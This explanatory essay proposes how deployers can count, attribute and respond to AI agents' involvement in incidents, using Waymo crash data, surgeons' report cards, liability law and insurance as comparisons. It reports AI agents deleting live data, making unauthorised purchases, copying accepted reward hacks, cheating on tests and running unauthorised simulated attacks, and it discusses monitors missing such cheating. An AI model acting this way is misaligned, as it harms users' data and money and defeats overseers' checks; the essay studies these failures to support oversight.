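The first argument for counting only incidents in which the AI system was at fault is fairness. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which an SUV driver tried to go around a Waymo car on a freeway and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. It seems unfair to hold this crash against Waymo unless its car had given the SUV driver a reason to go around it.

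Such cases make up much of the record. In an earlier six-month period, Understanding AI found 41 serious Waymo crashes that involved a driving error, and judged that other drivers were mostly or completely at fault in 37. If that judgment is right, a count of all 41 mostly reflects how other people drive.

A related argument is that a measure should track what its subject can change. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, turns this idea into rules for how a car must respond to danger. A car is responsible for an accident if it broke the rules, and there would be no accidents if every car followed them. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports this approach by arguing that it is "neither meaningful nor possible" for a car to avoid every situation in which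 others could hit it. When something blocks a driver's view, however, two cars can collide because of a third car that was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is then unclear whom to blame.

One reply to the case for counting only fault is that the comparison with human drivers can be fair even if the count itself is not. Human drivers also encounter other people's mistakes, so counting the resulting crashes gives Waymo no special disadvantage if the human benchmark includes them too and covers similar roads. Another reply is that a party can often prevent harm it is not to blame for. In three more of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, a passenger getting out of a Waymo car opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. The driving software had done nothing wrong, but Waymo may be able to prevent such injuries, and it would have less reason to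 try if it counted only its software's faults.

### Surgeons' report cards

A count that ignores blame can also discourage people from taking on dangerous work. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass patients in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" counted deaths whether or not anyone had made a mistake. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that are not in the data. A surgeon could still improve a score by turning away patients who seemed likely to die.

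Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for signs of this in the Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured patients' illness by their hospital spending in the year before treatment, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. After the two states introduced report cards, their bypass patients became about 4–5% less ill by this measure, relative to patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients did not become less ill. Hospitals cannot easily choose those patients, who arrive as emergencies, so the change among bypass patients was probably due to selection. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

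Surgeons in the two states also performed more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but the increase was entirely among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. The death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute this fall to surgeons operating on healthier patients, though the report cards made it seem that care was improving.

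One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues caution that the long-run effects could be better.

Counting only faults would probably have reduced the problem without removing it. Surgeons would have had less to fear from a blameless death, but difficult operations also give them more chances to make mistakes. Keeping the figures private might help too. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites two studies, including this one, which suggest that report cards affect patient selection only when they are public. Unfortunately, report cards also seem to affect quality only when they are public.

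### Fairness when the subject is software

An AI agent has no career to protect, but the people responsible for it may choose its work as the surgeons did. A developer could train an agent to refuse difficult jobs. At the cottage company, a manager who was responsible for the coding agent's record might give all the work on the live database to another team, even if the agent would do it best.

The fairness objection is weaker when the thing judged is software. A surgeon who loses a licence because of other people's mistakes suffers an injustice. If software has no interests of its own, as people usually assume, an agent that loses its access to a database does not. But the decision still has costs for people:

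- The developer may lose sales and reputation because of a defect in somebody else's tool.
- The deployer may lose a good agent and have to pay for a replacement or do the work by hand.
- Users may get slower service, or a less safe agent with a shorter record.

The developer can fairly complain if the record reflects risky work or other companies' mistakes. It has less reason than an individual driver to complain of bad luck, because one model may do millions of tasks for many customers, and luck matters less in a record that long. The deployer chose the agent and its permissions, so it has some control over the risks. Users often chose neither, and they can lose out if an unsafe agent stays in use or a safe one is withdrawn.

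Judging the software can also let people off too lightly. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman criticises state laws that hold owners, fleet operators or even the computer itself responsible when a software fault causes a crash, because they let the manufacturer escape responsibility. Similarly, the cottage company could withdraw its coding agent and never ask who gave it access to the live database.

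### Judging safety and deciding who pays

Whether an agent is safe is a separate question from who should pay for a loss. An incident can count in an agent's record even if nobody owes money for it, and a victim can receive compensation without proof that the agent is unsafe. Koopman notes that the law assigns blame mainly to allocate costs, which makes its findings a poor basis for a safety measure.

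*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) explains that the law's rules for dividing blame vary widely. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, after the reporter had logged it into an online grocery account. A court would have to decide how much of the fault was the reporter's. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a reporter who was even 1% at fault would get no compensation. In 33 other states, a claimant gets nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. Developers may often be able to argue that the user was at least half to blame.

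Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. One argument for applying it to developers is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. Haykel uses this argument to support shifting more liability to them, since they control an agent's design, training data and safety measures. One objection is that strict liability still requires proof of causation. The cottage company would still have to show that the coding agent, and not the database tool, caused the loss, which it cannot do from its logs.

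No-fault compensation avoids most of this difficulty by paying victims from a shared fund. The US fund for vaccine injuries has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund for AI agents would mainly need to confirm that a covered loss had occurred.

Haykel warns that developers might then invest less in safety, because the fund would pay for their mistakes. The fund could counter this by charging each developer according to its agents' involvement rate, much as some insurers charge drivers more after any accident. But the fund would need data that hardly exist yet, and the charges would give developers a reason to avoid dangerous work, as the report cards did for surgeons.

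### Whether penalties suppress reports

Penalising companies for their incidents can also make the count less accurate. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents, and one reports all ten while the other reports four. If customers avoid the company with the higher number, that company loses business for reporting honestly and has a reason to report less next year. Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes, partly so that they are not discouraged from reporting.

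AI companies say little in public about their failures. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began recording responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then had a recorded response. Knowing which company was responsible did not lead to more accountability, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response. Companies may stay silent because they fear penalties, or because they gain nothing by responding to a database built mainly from news stories.

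Companies will report incidents even when the numbers may be used against them, as driverless-car companies do. According to IIHS, around half of all ordinary crashes go unreported, and driverless-car companies are more likely than others to report every crash that qualifies. IIHS attributes this to the business risk of breaking the reporting rules. NHTSA, for example, took action against Cruise for failing to report a crash fully.

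Whether penalties suppress reports therefore seems to depend on what happens to companies that stay silent. Hiding a robotaxi crash on a public street is risky because there are witnesses. An AI agent's near miss inside a company's own systems may leave no trace that outsiders could find, so penalties are much more likely to stop companies from reporting it.

Governments could instead reward openness. Haykel discusses two 2025 bills that would give developers some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 would require outside audits in return, and the federal RISE Act would require detailed public documentation. Both schemes would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

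### Publishing both counts

In response to the dispute, Koopman proposes publishing figures for both all crashes and at-fault crashes, each compared with the same figure for human drivers. If a company's total and at-fault crashes both fall, its cars are probably making the roads safer. If only at-fault crashes fall, the cars may be shifting blame onto other people.

The at-fault figure is useful even when the total is low. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They argue that few people would accept this, and that a company should have to do better than human drivers on both the total and the at-fault figure. Publishing both figures also preserves more information, as the earlier comparison showed.

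Koopman would not rely on the at-fault figure until its supporters had provided:

- an objective way to assign blame, with open review and a source of funding that does not bias the result
- a way to divide blame that suits a safety measure, since state negligence rules often will not
- a rule for crashes that are in court or may end up there
- a correction for the companies' greater bargaining power in courts, arbitration and insurance claims
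- a rule for settlements that do not reveal who was at fault
- a measure that rewards defensive driving and discourages shifting blame.

Researchers have made some progress on the first of these. *CrashAgent* (2025) uses a language model to turn a federal crash report into a simulation and identify which vehicle was probably at fault. The program then checks the model's answer by changing how the vehicles behave in the simulation until the crash no longer happens. This can show that a driver could have prevented the crash, but not that the driver should have. In many crashes, either driver could have prevented the collision, so somebody would still have to decide what each could reasonably expect of the other.

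These requirements apply only to the at-fault figure. A company that knows its mileage, or how many tasks its agents have done, can publish its total incident rate without first meeting them.

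## How a deployer could track involvement and act on it

A company that runs AI agents could start counting their involvements in incidents now, in six steps. Most of the methods are established in other fields, but the combination is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried all of it on AI agents.

| Step | Established practice | Proposed for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define involvement and severity in advance | Written reporting rules, as for driverless cars | Counting involvement before anyone decides what caused the harm |
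| 2. Keep records | Software logs and version histories | The fuller list that Ezell and colleagues recommend |
| 3. Measure exposure for each kind of work | Rates per mile or per patient | Classes of work based on what an agent is able to damage |
| 4. Record fault separately | Crash records that note who was responsible | An "undetermined" label that can stay in place for good |
| 5. Compare like with like | Expected death rates for hospitals with different patients | The same calculation for agents with different tasks |
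| 6. Set an alarm | Sequential tests in factory inspection | The rates and responses suggested below |

### Involvement and severity

The cottage company could count an agent as involved if, in the 24 hours before the harm, it changed the affected system or supplied output that someone relied on to change it. Under this rule, the coding agent and the reviewing agent each have one involvement in the loss of the bookings, and the customer-service agent has none. The company should write the rule before the next incident, because afterwards everyone will know which agents each version of the rule would count.

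It also needs a severity scale. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports about AI agents, uses four levels: no real damage, a recoverable loss, a real cost to recover, and irreversible or critical harm. About 79% of the reports are in the two lowest levels and 3.4% are in the highest. The lost bookings belong in the highest level because three weeks of them cannot be recovered. With an hour-old backup, the same deletion would have been a recoverable loss.

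Severity scales can underrate an incident that does several kinds of moderate harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. Two of these, a flood of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never reached 4 in any, although regulators treated them as severe. The scale had no way to combine scores across categories. A company can avoid this problem by rating each incident as a whole.

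Under the first of the eight criteria, an incident is considered further only if AI was a causal factor. A company counting involvements would leave the question of causation until later, because often nobody can answer it.

### Records to keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs by default, including the agent's written reasoning, and put a redacted version in any incident report. Several items on their list would have helped the cottage company.

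| Record | What it could have shown about the lost bookings |
|---|---|
| The tool's state before, during and after the task | Which database the tool was connected to |
| How the agent gained access to the tool | Why a job on test data could reach live data |
| Errors that the tool returned | Whether the connection dropped |
| Change logs for the model and the code around it | Whether something had changed shortly before |

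The company would also have to save the review as the manager saw it, which matters whenever a person approves an agent's work.

Full logs are expensive to store and may contain customers' data. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend when an investigation begins, or set longer from the start for agents that do riskier work. The company has to keep the exposure record for longer than the logs, because otherwise it would know how many incidents an agent had last year but not how many tasks it did. This record has one line per task, giving the date, the versions in use, the kind of work and the number of tool calls. It contains nothing private, so the company can keep it for years.

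### Exposure and expected numbers

A sensible main unit would be tasks for the coding agent, tool calls for a database tool that several agents share, and hours of connection for the customer-service agent. The company can record all three, but it should choose the main unit for each in advance, or it will be tempted to pick whichever makes an agent look best.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a way to separate work by risk, based on how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Deleting data is irreversible, for example, while work in a test environment is usually reversible. The cottage company could use three classes: work on test copies, reading live data, and changing live data. With more classes, most would have no incidents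 to compare.

The company can then calculate how many involvements to expect from each agent, given its mix of work. The two coding agents in the earlier example had overall rates of 6.0 and 4.0 per 10,000 tasks, and the careful agent looked worse because it did most of the live work. Together they had 28 involvements in 100,000 tasks on test copies and 72 in 100,000 on the live database. At these combined rates, the company would expect 63.2 involvements from the careful agent and 36.8 from the other, given the work each did.

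| | Actual involvements | Expected involvements | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 60 | 63.2 | 0.95 |
| Other agent | 40 | 36.8 | 1.09 |

The ranking is now correct, though the adjustment covers only the differences the company has recorded.

### A second label for fault

For each involvement, someone also labels the agent's role as "contributed," "did not contribute," or "undetermined." The label includes who decided and when. If evidence turns up later, the company can change the label without changing the involvement count.

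Incident forms should include "undetermined" as an acceptable answer. If a form offers only yes or no, a busy engineer will guess, and readers won't be able to tell the guesses from findings. A language model can suggest a label, but its attributions are wrong too often for it to decide alone. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises keeping the assignment of causes under human control. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, so an engineer who blames the model by default will often be wrong.

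### An alarm for a doubled rate

Banks monitor fraud, accept that some will happen, and act when losses rise above a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI harm that never stops entirely, with "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution" as the trigger.

Suppose the usual rate for a kind of work is 2 involvements per 10,000 tasks, and the company wants to know if an agent's rate has reached 4. A sequential test lets the company check after every task without the repeated checks making a false alarm more likely. If the company instead waited for a fixed number of tasks before testing, a bad agent would keep working in the meantime.

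The test compares how probable the record is at each rate. Let y be the number of involvements and E the exposure in units of 10,000 tasks. If involvements follow a Poisson distribution, a record of y is 2^y × e^(−2E) times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. The logarithm of this ratio is the score:

score = y ln 2 − 2E.

The company adds 0.69 to the score for each involvement and subtracts 2 for every 10,000 tasks, the number of involvements expected at the usual rate. For an agent with mixed work, the company instead subtracts the number expected for that mix.

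The alarm bound depends on the error rates the company will tolerate. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a doubled rate, the bound is ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89. If the score falls to the lower bound, ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, the company stops the test and treats the rate as normal. After 30,000 tasks, an agent with 13 involvements scores 3.01 and triggers the alarm, while 12 involvements would give a score of only 2.32.

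| Tasks completed | Involvements expected at the usual rate | Involvements needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 30,000 | 6 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 |

The cottage company's coding agent, with two involvements in 4,000 tasks, scores 0.59, far short of the bound.

The plain test works poorly for permanent monitoring, because a long good record delays detection of a recent decline. An agent with 20 involvements in 100,000 tasks scores −6.1. If an update then doubled its involvement rate, the score would take about 120,000 more tasks to trigger the alarm. Factory inspectors avoid this delay by ignoring the lower bound and resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below zero. With that change, the alarm would come on average about 28,000 tasks after the rate doubled.

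The drawback is that every agent will eventually cause a false alarm. With this bound, an agent involved in incidents at the usual rate causes one about every 300,000 tasks. A company with 100 such agents that each do 10,000 tasks a month would get about three false alarms a month, so it might choose a higher bound.

The alarm also depends on an accurate estimate of the usual rate. If the company believes the rate is 2 per 10,000 when it is really 3, the score drifts upwards and even ordinary agents cause frequent alarms. The company should also keep to the rule of counting each cause once, because five deletions from one defective tool would otherwise add 3.47 to the score, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

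### When to review, restrict or suspend

An alarm shows that an agent's record is unusual but doesn't identify the cause. The company should therefore start with a response that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and save stronger measures for when it has stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One involvement with little or no lasting harm | Read the logs and label fault |
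| An alarm | Review recent work, and have a person approve risky actions |
| A second alarm on a fresh count, or a review that finds repeated contributions | Withdraw permission for the kind of work affected |
| Severe harm, or an attempt that could have caused it | Suspend the relevant permission at once, then investigate |
| Further alarms after the permissions are cut, with no fix in sight | Suspend that version of the agent |

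The company can run the test with both bounds on the fresh count. An agent at the usual rate would then have about a 5% chance of a second alarm, compared with about 90% for an agent at double the rate. If people are now catching the agent's mistakes, both the second count and the usual rate should include stopped attempts.

A deployer can act on the fourth row without waiting for statistics. Gomez and colleagues list a few events that call for escalation before anyone confirms harm, such as a developer losing control of a model. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even one case of smallpox. The cottage company's list could include an agent trying to delete live data without permission, even if the attempt fails.

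Other triggers can be simple numbers. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance use thresholds that include more than 10% of users affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a cost above €100,000. They also require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, so many small losses can count as one large one. A small company could use lower thresholds to decide when an engineer must tell the directors.

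Triggers work only if somebody can see the relevant data. In the companion article *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point out that journalists and intelligence agencies found some influence campaigns that had produced no signal in any developer's systems. Similarly, a guest who arrives at a double-booked cottage may reveal a fault that no log recorded. The deployer should therefore include complaints to the support team in the same count.

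The responses also need to take effect. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that stops the action, and notes that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't remove any of its capabilities. If the company wants the coding agent to stay away from live data, it should revoke the agent's credentials. Jarmak also recommends restoring authority for one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another. For example, completing a thousand jobs without incident on test copies would not justify letting the agent delete live bookings again.

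Some of the immediate response can be automatic. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for incidents after each of an agent's actions, has the agent contain and repair the damage, and then writes a rule to block similar actions. In tests on three kinds of agent, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage. However, the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred. That may be acceptable for a quick repair, but a company should not let an agent keep its own safety record.

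### Copies, updates and tools

Unlike different human drivers, copies of an agent usually share the same weights, so a company can collect evidence quickly by scoring them together. Suppose 100 copies each do 100 tasks a day, and a bad update raises their rate from 2 to 10 involvements per 10,000 tasks. On the first day, the company should expect ten involvements instead of two. Ten involvements would give the copies a combined score of 4.9, well above the alarm bound. If the company scored each copy separately, a single copy would need five involvements in its 100 tasks to trigger the alarm, and probably none would have that many.

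A deployer should therefore count incidents mainly by version of the agent, not by copy. But because copies share weights, they can also fail together. Suppose a coding agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of tasks, and a reviewing agent misses 10% of those mistakes. A dangerous mistake will then get past review in one task in 1,000. If both agents use the same model, and the reviewer misses 60% of the mistakes because it has the same blind spots, the rate rises to six in 1,000.

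Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. The agents could cheat by passing an automated check without doing the task properly. When they saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

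The results are good evidence that agents sharing a workspace do not fail independently, although cheating on a test task is not an incident. After an outbreak, a company should remove the bad example from the workspace, since marking it as wrong may not be enough.

Each update leaves the company with little data on the new version. The company should start a new score for each version and supervise it more closely at first. If the change is small, credibility weighting lets the company keep some of the old record. With both bounds, the test takes a little over 30,000 tasks on average to clear an agent that is involved in incidents at the usual rate. At the cottage company's pace, the model would probably change several times before the agent completed that many tasks.

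The model is also only one part of the agent, so the company should record separate versions for the model, its instructions and each tool, and avoid changing two at once. Suppose the coding agent's rate triples in a week when both its model and the database tool changed. The tool is the likelier cause if another agent that uses it also got worse without a model change, while the model is likelier if only the coding agent got worse. The version history should also include rules that a system like AIR adds after an incident.

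### Missing reports and avoided work

A manager whose bonus depends on an agent's record has a reason to leave incidents out. The simplest protection is to have someone outside the team that runs the agent count incidents from logs, restored backups and complaints instead of self-reports, without seeing the agents' names.

Even careful monitoring misses some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its tests of AI models, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found. AISI still describes the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

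A deployer can estimate how many incidents it missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they failed to see. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 20 incidents, staff report 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported half of the incidents the monitor found. If they also reported half of the rest, the true total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five are missing. This method assumes that the lists are independent. If both tend to include the obvious incidents, the true total is higher than the estimate.

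Outsiders can also reveal that reports are missing. GovAI notes that the public learned of several recent incidents involving AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and AI firms' own disclosures, even though some jurisdictions already require reports.

Avoiding dangerous work is harder to detect because it leaves no incident. The company can track how much risky work each agent does and how often it refuses a task or passes it on. If an agent's record improves while its share of live work falls from 40% to 10%, the agent may not have become safer. When one agent hands a task to another, both should count as involved if harm follows within the time window. Assigning a job at random among the agents that are good enough for it also prevents anyone from protecting a favourite.

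A developer could also manipulate exposure by splitting each job into three small tasks, which would cut the involvement rate by two-thirds. A deployer could detect this by recording tool calls and hours alongside tasks, since only the number of tasks would jump.

### Test results as a substitute for field data

Most companies won't have tens of thousands of tasks on one version of an agent, so they may be tempted to use published test results instead. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

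Some of the scenarios closely resemble real incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). Differences that large are unlikely to be luck, but smaller ones could be. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

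Nobody appears to have shown that these rates predict incidents, though a link is plausible. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view in the title, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But this evidence is about how a habit develops in a model, and it does not show that a company using a model with a 4% cheating rate will lose fewer databases than one using a model with an 8% rate.

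Many incidents involve honest mistakes or faulty tools, which a test of cheating would not measure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in what they read, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, so one score cannot stand for safety in general. A cheating rate also does not measure the size of the harm. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

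Results may not carry over between versions or between tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a very low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. These results don't contradict each other, because both the models and the tests differ, but a company that saw only one would have had a very different impression from a company that saw only the other. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so it tested the model without some of the protection customers have.

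To settle the matter, researchers would need involvement rates for many models doing similar work. Even with all 20 of Gray Swan's models, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance. Until then, a company can best use test results to decide how closely to supervise a new agent at first. It can also run the same private set of scenarios before and after each update to catch some faults before they reach customers.

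### Insurance for AI agents

Insurers have more experience than anyone in pricing involvement, but many are avoiding AI risk. In July, insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

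Many other policies don't mention AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that insurers never wrote conventional policies with agents in mind. A later article, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are starting to state that they cover AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

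The wording of an exclusion can bring back the problem of attribution. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. If a policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI, an insurer might refuse to pay for the lost bookings because an agent ran the script, even if the database tool was at fault. The company would then lose coverage under a broad involvement rule and get no benefit from a good record. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

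Insurers have good reason to be cautious when many of their customers use models with the same weights. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a large AI loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely have more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and the losses come from a fault that affects them all at once, the average is still ten, but the insurer has no claims in most years and 1,000 in a year when the fault occurs. The insurer could not detect the risk of simultaneous claims from each customer's involvement rate, even if every rate were accurate.

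Some new companies are trying to fill the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer would see both the incidents and the amount of work, so it could calculate a rate. Erin Kenneally says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company wants to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, but the trade press describes the same trend.

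None of these reports describes an insurer that sets premiums by an agent's involvement rate. For now, the cottage company should ask its insurer in writing whether it would cover an incident like the loss of the bookings if nobody could establish the cause.
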